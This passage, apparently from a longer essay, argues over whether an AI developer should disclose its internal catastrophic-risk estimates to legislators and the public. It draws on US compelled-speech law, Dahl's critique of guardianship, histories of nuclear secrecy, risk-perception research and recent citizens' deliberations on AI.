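| Strict scrutiny | The default for laws that dictate what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it; few laws survive |
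| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Some commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

In xAI's case, Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he relied on the interests of consumers. A customer might want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data, and he saw nothing political in that. But he thought there was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. On 18 November 2026, the company asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse his decision, and the court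 had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger state laws on frontier AI safety.

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for knowledge about risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let California require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked the state from requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, which it thought would make companies predict an uncertain future and express value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the state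 can still try to prove its case at trial.

By this reasoning, a law could probably require an AI developer to report facts such as how many safety incidents it had last year. The 2% estimate is a prediction, and the firm's reasons for accepting a 3% ceiling are value judgments, so both look more like the climate-risk reports. Courts may not uphold a requirement to disclose them just because the subject is scientific. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

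The democratic ground could make a disclosure law harder to defend. To avoid strict scrutiny, the state has to show that it is regulating commercial speech, most easily by saying that the information helps people choose products. If it says instead that citizens need the information to decide whether to restrict the technology, opponents can argue that the law compels political speech. The autonomy ground may therefore do better in American courts, even though individuals can do almost nothing with the risk estimate. Supporters of California's law have tried to combine both grounds. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends transparency as informing people "as both consumers and citizens", and the Open Markets Institute calls it a prerequisite for democratic oversight.

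States still have some room to require disclosure. In the climate case, the court thought California could use less burdensome methods, such as encouraging voluntary reports. It also suggested that the state could estimate companies' indirect emissions itself. A state could hardly estimate the risk from an AI model it had never seen, so it would have a better argument than California did that it needed the developer's figures.

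Legislators could also ask for documents that already exist. When the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on social media reports in 2024, it suggested that the state could still require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies. A law that made the firm publish its existing risk ceiling would be similar, since the firm would have to disclose its policy and not its opinion of AI risk. But a firm could avoid the law by never writing a ceiling down.

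A firm may have a moral duty to disclose risks even where the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing it to. Similarly, American law generally doesn't require a passer-by to warn a stranger who is walking towards a collapsed bridge, but the passer-by still ought to do so.

### Before any law requires it

Some people would accept that the public should have the information but say that only the state has a duty to provide it. On this view, the legislature decides what companies must disclose, and a company that obeys the law has done its part. The view has some appeal, because if the firm published its 2% estimate voluntarily, it might lose customers to a rival that said nothing about its own model's 5% risk, whereas a law would require both to disclose.

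Voluntary openness also has a poor record. Calland describes a Save the Children index that rated the transparency of 25 oil and gas companies, 23 of which scored below 30%. The three Canadian companies ranked first, second and fifth, and Canada had the strongest disclosure rules of the ten home countries in a related study. Three companies are too few to show that the rules caused the difference, but the low scores elsewhere suggest that most companies won't reveal much unless they have to. The British nuclear waste company Nirex adopted a thorough openness policy, monitored by an outside panel, but only after the government refused it permission in 1997 to investigate a possible disposal site and it realised that people saw it as secretive.

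This is a good argument for passing laws, but it doesn't show that companies have no duty to disclose without them. In *My Vote Counts*, the court held that political parties already had a constitutional duty to record and disclose their funding, even though Parliament still had to write the rules. A company could likewise have a moral duty to disclose before a statute sets out the details.

The licensing case also shows a problem with waiting for a law to require disclosure. The legislature was deciding whether to regulate the firm, and the firm's silence may have helped defeat the bill. The firm can't reasonably defend that silence by saying that no law required it to speak. This objection to the firm's defense is most convincing if the firm lobbied against the bill, and less so if it stayed out of the debate.

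Before there is a law, the firm's duty can be fairly modest. The firm should keep its estimate and the evidence for it, avoid misleading legislators, and tell the committee in charge of the bill that the estimate exists, so that the committee can demand it. This would put the firm at little disadvantage, even if its rivals did nothing. The firm can usually wait to publish all the evidence until there is a law that applies to everyone. But if the vote is a week away and no committee could obtain the estimate in time, the firm should publish it.

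## Does the history of nuclear secrecy support rule by experts?

The firm's managers might say that legislators shouldn't decide about licensing, because the risks of AI are too technical for them and a mistake could kill thousands of people. This is an argument for guardianship, and it challenges premise 1, that a society should decide collectively about risks that all its members bear. Nuclear weapons are a good test of the argument, since small groups have made secret decisions about them for more than eighty years.

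### The case for guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) set out the case for guardianship before arguing against it. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he meant the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Plato thought a well-trained minority could have all three, and Confucius held a similar view.

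Many brutal regimes have claimed to be guardians, but Dahl didn't think this refuted guardianship, because democracy would also look bad if we judged it as harshly. Guardians need only be good enough by human standards. He thought nuclear weapons policy gave guardianship its strongest support, since few policies are as complex and none could harm so many people. A defender could add that nobody can undo a nuclear war, so voters who chose badly might never have another election in which to correct their mistake.

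### Dahl's replies

Dahl first replied that decisions about nuclear weapons are partly moral. Someone has to decide whether it is right to threaten a war that would be monstrous to fight, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing how a warhead works doesn't help much with these questions. Dahl suspected that specialists might even be worse than other people at answering them, because they may find them so disturbing that they avoid thinking about them.

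Dahl argued that expertise today is narrow and that no single science combines the moral and technical understanding that good policy needs. His argument is a reply to the suggestion, which a defender of guardianship could make, that we train people in both ethics and engineering. Dahl proposed testing anyone who claimed to have such a combined science by asking them to propose policies in a dozen different fields and having experts in each field examine the answers.

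Experts also make mistakes in their own fields. American planners put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, although critics warned of the consequences. The Soviet Union did the same, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. In 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence still had no reliable emergency power supply. These examples support outside scrutiny of experts more than replacing them with voters, who would probably have been no better at checking the power supply.

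Dahl's argument about risk is harder to answer. He imagined a choice between two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first is more likely to succeed, but if it failed, the war would kill nearly all Americans. The second is less likely to succeed, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. If the chances of war were 1% and 4%, the expected number of deaths would be about the same, and expertise in physics could not settle which strategy to prefer. In practice, experts can also only guess at the probabilities. Dahl also cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Many reversed their choice when the same options were worded differently, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones.

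In the licensing case, the firm's staff may well be the best people to estimate the chance of disaster. But that doesn't qualify them to decide that anything below 3% is acceptable.

Dahl's last reply was that delegating a decision is different from giving up control over it. A legislature that lets an agency set safety rules for reactors can later change the rules or abolish the agency. Guardians would hold their authority permanently, and the people could take it back only by revolution. So the success of expert agencies in democracies is not evidence for guardianship. Dahl also thought that people learn from their political mistakes, but this argument is weak here because a nuclear war might leave few people to learn from it.

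The point about delegation matters most to the argument from self-government. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), Dahl wrote that citizens need to be able to judge either the issues or the terms on which they can safely let others decide them. They can't judge those terms if they don't know what their delegates are doing. Secrecy can therefore turn delegation into something close to guardianship, even if the constitution stays the same.

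### Dahl on secrecy and the minipopulus

Dahl saw this problem early. His essay *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953) appeared soon after reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. In passages that Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints, he wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader's had. But he thought that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy presented choices that seemed to defy wide popular understanding and control. He allowed that this might be a healthy democracy going through a passing adjustment.

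By the 1980s, Dahl had a proposal for the part of the problem that secrecy didn't explain. A "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens would spend a year studying one important issue, meeting by telecommunications with help from scholars and staff, and then rank the main policy options. They couldn't make law, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. Their ranking was meant to show what the whole public would prefer if it were equally well informed. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI that would closely resemble Dahl's minipopulus.

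Dahl worried that the scholars might become guardians themselves, so he wanted professional associations, rather than the government, to appoint them. A bigger gap in his sketch is that independent scholars, who were supposed to supply the best knowledge available, can't supply what officials have classified. A minipopulus on the licensing bill would have spent a year studying AI without hearing about the 2% estimate. Whether ordinary citizens could handle such material is a separate, empirical question.

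### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who was also at the meeting, recalled in an interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did some calculations and found the idea incredibly unlikely.

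The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. In a secret 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that these losses always exceeded the gains. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, their superiors did not tell them directly why anyone wanted the data.

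The experts were right about the physics, and a referendum would not have improved their calculations, but someone also had to decide what chance of destroying the world was acceptable. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, which said Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan's summary of the same article gives a calculated chance of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as large. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and said there was no chance whatever. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in his blog Restricted Data that it is hard to say how seriously the scientists took the danger.

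If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he made an extraordinary moral decision, accepting a risk equivalent to up to 6,900 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting anyone born later. He reportedly thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. That was a good reason to reconsider how much risk was worth taking, but people outside the project couldn't raise it.

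During the war, publishing the question would have revealed the bomb to Germany. That was an excellent reason not to hold a public debate, but it didn't rule out asking a few elected leaders, and Bethe mentions nobody above Compton in his account. Secrecy also made the later scare worse. Bethe said Compton kept worrying because he never saw the reassuring calculations, and the government did not declassify the 1946 report until 1979.

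### The British decision of 1947

In Britain, secrecy excluded ministers as well as voters. On 8 January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five colleagues decided to develop an atomic bomb. They met as a special cabinet committee, GEN 163, without the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, or the President of the Board of Trade, Stafford Cripps, who had both objected to the cost of an earlier atomic project. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision. Attlee later explained that he had not trusted some colleagues with such secrets.

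Parliament learned of the programme in May 1948, when the defence minister, answering a question, said that Britain was developing atomic weapons and declined to say more. Attlee's government spent close to £100 million on atomic energy without openly telling Parliament how much, which surprised Winston Churchill when he returned to office in 1951. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

Parliament would probably have approved the bomb, so the secrecy may not have changed the result, but it did prevent a debate about whether a country still rationing food should spend its money this way. It is hard to see how knowing that Britain wanted a bomb would have helped anyone else build one. Van Buuren notes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that voters in France and Sweden, as in Britain, knew little about their governments' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons, or about the costs and risks.

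### Fallout in the Marshall Islands

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. President Eisenhower's government had approved the test series, and the Atomic Energy Commission ran it with the military. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The Americans evacuated Rongelap, the worst affected of these atolls, about two days later.

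On 11 March the commission announced that the test had unexpectedly exposed some islanders and Americans to radiation, but that there were no burns and everyone was well. Many people from Rongelap had already been sick, and burns and hair loss soon followed. At the end of the month the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the islanders had seemed "well and happy" when he visited them. He also said the fishing boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. One of its 23 crew died that September.

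The commission waited until February 1955 to publish how far dangerous fallout could spread. It then said that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so badly that survival could have depended on shelter or evacuation. American towns had been planning their civil defence without this information for almost a year. According to *Atomic Secrecy*, a Nevada test in April 1953 had already spread fallout as far as New York state and exposed children in southern Utah to high levels of radioactive iodine.

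The commission had a real security concern, because fallout can reveal how a bomb works. Scientists in other countries inferred part of Bravo's design from the ash on the fishing boat. But the commission could have published the size of the contaminated area without releasing a chemical analysis. Once people knew more about fallout, many wanted the tests to stop, and their pressure contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

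### French tests in Polynesia

France did not sign that treaty. It exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, then tested underground there until 1996. Charles de Gaulle and later presidents made the decisions in Paris, while the armed forces and the atomic energy agency measured the fallout. After the first test contaminated the island of Mangareva, a military doctor suggested that it might be necessary to understate the real figures to keep the inhabitants' trust.

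In July 1974 the cloud from a French nuclear test called Centaure drifted towards Tahiti, the most populated island in French Polynesia. Officials did not warn residents, although the cloud took almost two days to arrive. In 2021 Sébastien Philippe and two colleagues used declassified files to recalculate the radiation doses. They estimated that about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population, could have received a dose above the threshold French law uses for compensation. France did not create a compensation scheme until 2010, 36 years after the test.

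France could have warned parents to keep their children indoors without telling its adversaries anything useful. The autonomy ground also supported a warning, because parents could have acted on it that afternoon. This ground matters even more for the Marshall Islanders, who could not vote in American elections and so could not appeal to the democratic ground.

### What the guardians did well and badly

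The experts were most reliable when they had little reason to prefer one answer over another. If the bomb had been likely to ignite the atmosphere, the physicists would have died too, so they had a strong reason to get the calculation right. Officials did much worse when the truth would have embarrassed their own programme, as in the Marshall Islands and Polynesia, where they had the technical knowledge but not enough of what Dahl called virtue.

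Four cases can't settle the matter, especially since historians tend to study secrets that hid something bad. A defender of guardianship can also point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Secrecy may have contributed to that impressive record, but we don't know how much of it was luck. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* profiles the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who counts nine occasions on which American presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

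### Are nuclear weapons compatible with democracy?

Scarry thinks nuclear weapons would undermine democracy even without secrecy. She calls them "out of ratio" because they let very few people kill very many. The American constitution restrained war by requiring Congress to declare it and large numbers of citizens to be willing to fight it. A president can launch a nuclear attack without meeting either requirement. She concludes that people must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy.

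Van Buuren agrees that the two are incompatible, but she separates conflicts that the weapons make unavoidable from those that depend on a country's strategy.

| Conflict with democracy | Source of the conflict | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One leader can order a launch | A strategy of fast, certain retaliation | Planning to retaliate later, or involving more people in decisions to strike first |
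| Leaders hide whether they would really use the weapons | A belief that threats must sound sincere | Trusting the arsenal's existence to deter attack |
| Governments hide costs, accidents and past decisions | Strategy, and a wish to avoid scrutiny | Limiting secrecy to technical details |
| Voters may be unable to hold anyone to account after a nuclear war | The weapons' speed and destructiveness | Disarmament |
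| The weapons threaten everyone, but only some countries' citizens have a say | The weapons' global reach | Disarmament, or a world government |

Her account is more useful than Scarry's for judging nuclear secrecy because it shows that much of that secrecy is a choice. The need for speed, for example, is a good reason to exclude Congress when missiles are minutes away. Michael Krepon of Arms Control Wonk makes this point, and thinks the leader's wisdom and temperament matter most at such a moment. But a decision to strike first usually allows more time. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would leave two or three days to make it. India plans for delayed retaliation, which in principle leaves time to consult more people even after an attack.

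The argument from deterrence is more troubling for a democrat. Suppose most citizens want to threaten retaliation but never carry it out. If they vote for this policy openly, their enemies will know that the threat is empty. Candidates who would never launch must therefore sound like candidates who would, and voters can't tell them apart. A country could avoid this problem by assuming that its weapons deter enemies just by existing. Van Buuren admits that it would be hard to agree on this assumption with confidence, given the consequences if it were wrong.

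Secrecy also keeps bomb designs from other countries and stops enemies from finding the weapons they would need to destroy in a first strike. Van Buuren thinks the case for some nuclear secrecy is strong, but she complains that nobody knows how much is enough, so officials tend to keep too much secret. She cites a finding that American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, and notes that officials denied accidents and understated costs. Officials don't need to do any of this to keep bomb designs secret.

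### How private AI development differs

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) warns against treating the bomb as a close parallel to newer technologies such as AI. He points out that they are not weapons, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies may do much of the work that governments did on the bomb.

Some of these differences weaken the case for secrecy. Disclosing the firm's 2% estimate does not make it useless, as disclosing a bluff would, and a legislature can debate a licensing bill for months. The need to keep dangerous details from adversaries does apply to AI. It justifies protecting, for example, a method for making a pathogen, but not hiding the chance that the model will help someone make one.

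AI developers also have a weaker claim to special competence than the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition did. Those physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, and later experiments could check their assumptions. AI developers have no settled method for estimating the chance that a model will escape human control. Their main advantage over outsiders is access to evidence, which they could share.

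Most importantly, elected officials at least formally controlled the nuclear programmes. Attlee answered to Parliament, even though he told it very little. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how, in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The president appointed the commissioners and Congress funded their work. Voters could remove these politicians, but secrecy often kept voters from knowing when they should.

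Nobody elected the firm's managers, and voters can't remove them. In that respect, the managers have a weaker claim to decide in secret than Attlee did. But they are not guardians in Dahl's full sense, because a legislature can still regulate the firm or stop it from releasing its model. The licensing bill was an attempt to use that power, and the firm kept its estimate from the legislators voting on the bill.

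## Can the public make use of technical knowledge about risk?

Suppose the firm publishes everything a month before the vote on the licensing bill, including the 2% estimate and 300 pages of test results. Sceptics have at least three reasons to expect little good from this. Citizens may not understand the material. They may understand it and still misjudge the danger, because people misjudge risks in predictable ways. Or the material may divide them further, if each side takes it as support for what it already believed. People often treat these objections as one, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a plain summary would help readers who can't follow the statistics, but not readers who don't want to believe them.

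### Lippmann, Brennan and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that the modern world is too large and complicated for anyone to know at first hand, so people act on simplified pictures of it in their heads. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he concluded that no citizen, including himself, can judge every public question. He wanted specialists to collect facts for officials and the public to step in only occasionally, to back one side or the other.

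The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He cites evidence that many voters lack basic political knowledge, and argues that people have a right not to live under an incompetent group's decisions. He therefore wants us to consider giving knowledgeable citizens more power, such as extra votes. This resembles the guardianship that Dahl rejected, but is milder.

Neither argument helps the firm much. Brennan objects to ignorant decisions, and the firm kept the legislators ignorant. Voters who had passed an exam would need the 2% estimate just as much. Lippmann suggested that outsiders who can't judge the merits of a dispute notice which side is less willing to submit its claims to inquiry. A voter who knows no statistics could apply this rule to a firm that won't let anyone check its safety claims.

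John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but not his conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He feared that experts who lost touch with the public would become a class with interests of their own. He thought citizens needed only to judge how other people's findings bear on their common concerns, not to carry out the investigations themselves. A legislator who can't test a model for dangerous abilities could still see why a 2% chance of disaster matters to a licensing bill.

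Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where a shoe pinches applies poorly to catastrophic risks, because nobody has experienced the harm yet. His model of democracy as a kind of experiment has the same problem. Citizens can still say how much protection they want and what they would give up for it.

### Dirt, dread and electric shocks

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm. Further work costing $9.3 million would have raised the number to 245 days. But no children played there, because the site was a swamp. Breyer blamed such waste on a circle of public alarm, rigid laws and uncertain science. He proposed that a small group of civil servants,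 with some protection from political pressure, should set priorities among risks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified one cause of such alarm, which he called probability neglect. When a possible harm provokes strong feelings, people concentrate on the harm and give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, people were willing to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If voters thought about AI disasters this way, they would react to an estimate of 0.02% almost as strongly as to one of 2%, and publishing the correct figure would do little good.

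The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a more favorable account of public fears. In the late 1970s he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year. The League's members thought nuclear power caused very few deaths in a typical year, but they also cared about features that a death count leaves out, such as dread, lack of control, and the chance of killing many people at once.

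Like Dahl's two strategies for preventing nuclear war, two technologies can have the same expected number of deaths and still differ in ways that matter. If one kills 100 people every year and another has a 2% chance each year of killing 5,000, someone could reasonably fear the second more, because a disaster that large could overwhelm the hospitals and perhaps nobody could stop it once it started. Sunstein doubted that lay people's fears always reflect values like these, and thought that many come from factual mistakes. Both views are probably right, since lack of control is a good reason to worry more about a danger, but ignoring its probability is a mistake. The firm should therefore publish more than a single number, because people would also want to know whether anyone could contain the disaster and who would suffer most.

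People may also worry too little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about human extinction have not produced sustained public action on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. So a firm can't assume that hiding its risk estimate protects the public from panic.

Breyer's concern about priorities is harder to answer. If one firm publishes a 2% risk estimate and its rivals publish nothing, legislators may focus only on the most honest company. But that is a reason to get comparable estimates from every developer, which Breyer's civil servants would also need.

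### Does knowledge divide people?

The best-known evidence that knowledge can divide people comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, including Slovic (2017). They think some factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Like Downs's voter, someone gains almost nothing from being right about climate change, but she may lose her friends if she disagrees with all of them.

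In 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a willingness to use it. Each participant then interpreted the results of an imaginary experiment. Some of them read about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which shows that patients did better without the cream. The researchers chose numbers that would mislead anyone who took a shortcut, such as noticing only that 223 is much larger than 75 or 107. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime data from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer only sometimes favoured the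 ban.

59% of participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. On the gun ban question, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. People whose politics matched the right answer were more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't, by 25 percentage points among less numerate participants and 45 points among highly numerate ones. This 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points.

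Later studies have mostly failed to find that numeracy widens the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. The count depends partly on what qualifies as a replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they had reproduced the effect with data about immigration. But they did not find more polarisation among the most numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues list their study as a failure. Another study they list as a failure, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people on topics such as masks and vaccines and found that Democrats and Republicans read the figures about equally well.

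Kahan did not accept all of this. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* had found motivated reasoning in general but no extra effect of numeracy. In a 2017 email to the two researchers, reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan complained that their sample was smaller than his and varied differently in numeracy and ideology.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a test to meet that kind of objection. They used the original numbers with a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was representative enough. They covered health care, immigration, policing and taxes as well as guns. More numerate people did better whether or not the right answer suited their politics. Across all five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side. On guns,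 this gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, the reverse of the 2013 pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

Political bias in reading data therefore seems real but fairly modest, and there is little reason to fear that people become more biased as they get better with numbers. Kahan and colleagues also stress that few factual questions become tied to people's identity. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

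The 59% who got the answer wrong may be more worrying for disclosure. When most readers misread evidence, publishing it can make a majority vote less accurate, as the jury model showed. But the researchers designed their table to be hard. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a common error is to compare the raw counts, 223 and 107, when the answer depends on fractions. A company that wanted people to understand such results could print the last column.

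### Briefing ordinary people about AI

Few citizens decide how to vote by studying a table alone for ten minutes. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which gives people more help. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then talk in small groups, question competing experts and retake the survey. Fishkin and his colleagues have often found that participants learn a lot and that average opinion moves substantially. The two sides may also move closer together on complex policies, as opposed to symbolic disputes about identity.

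Several groups have recently tried something similar with AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on four days of meetings in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers chose 40 by a lottery weighted to resemble the population. The weighting mattered because university-educated people were more willing to attend. They made up 44% of everyone who replied, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group.

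The participants heard from researchers and members of parliament about how AI works, what resources it needs and how governments might regulate it. They then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey, they rated the organisers as highly neutral and said they had become more favourable to AI. The survey can't show how much they learned, or whether people who threw the letter away would have reacted the same way. The participants did not propose that developers publish their estimates of catastrophic risk, an omission that may reflect the briefings as much as the citizens' priorities.

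The same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if, for example, users had to approve each final action. Companies including Meta and Microsoft collaborated on the project, which was about how to design products rather than whether to restrict them.

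Control groups help to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news during the same period. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, the Stanford lab compared 254 participants with 340 people who did not take part. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, an earlier controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found that people became more supportive of using AI in public decisions after learning about specific uses.

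A public event at Harvard in March 2026 was much closer to the subject of the licensing bill. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

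The change was smaller than the medians suggest. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 54 of the 89 chose the same one both times. The average rose by about six points. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, nobody tested what they had learned, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The survey therefore shows that an hour of argument can change some people's estimates, but not that it makes those estimates more accurate.

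The Swiss participants became more favourable to AI, while the Harvard audience became more worried. The people and the questions were also different, so we can't attribute this to the speakers alone. But the difference is a good reason to care who writes the briefing and to let people with opposing views check it.

These experiments suggest that ordinary people can engage with expert material about AI when they have time and help. They provide much less evidence about whether people can weigh a developer's own test results for a catastrophic risk. The format also includes few people, so everyone else would have to learn from the results of the deliberations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) that deliberative polls rarely involve more than a few hundred participants, and that citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and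 200.

### What people want to know

Surveys offer only indirect evidence about what the public wants developers to disclose. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate its development strictly. The most popular statement, with 90% agreement, was that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine. This information helps people decide how to treat a chatbot, so the result fits the argument from autonomy better than the one from democracy. Only about one in ten invitees replied, and the EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have deterred some.

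Support for protecting whistleblowers is closer to a demand for knowledge about risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Californians were concerned about several risks from AI, especially to privacy and cybersecurity, and that significant majorities supported policies such as whistleblower protection. People who want employees to be able to report dangers presumably think companies might otherwise hide them, but they may want the reports to go to a regulator and have no wish to read them.

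The Swiss survey also suggests that universities and research institutes, rather than technology companies, should explain the information. Of the respondents, 57% had high trust in these institutions to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with only 10% for technology companies. A company's summary of its own test results might therefore persuade few people, even if it were accurate.

### Citizens, experts and values

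Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims, and that politicians, officials and experts should work out the means. Voters might decide, for example, that no company may take more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Engineers and regulators would then determine which safeguards keep the risk within that limit. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends a similar division. It argues that assemblies are very good at judging how much risk a society should bear, which doesn't usually require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem.

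This arrangement reduces what citizens need to know, but they can't choose sensible aims without some knowledge of the means. If reducing the risk from 2% to one in 10,000 would delay a cancer drug by a month, most people would probably accept the delay, but many would not if it took 20 years. Citizens also need some way to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims they chose. Most of the 300 pages of test results wouldn't help them do either, but knowing the estimated risk and how long it would take to reduce it clearly would.

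The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a deeper difficulty in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), arguing that experts make value choices when they give advice. They decide which questions to study, what to assume when evidence is lacking, and how sure to be before they warn of a danger. If the firm's safety staff were split between 0.1% and 4%, for example, someone must have chosen to report the rough average of 2%. A person who thought it much worse to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it might have reported 4%.

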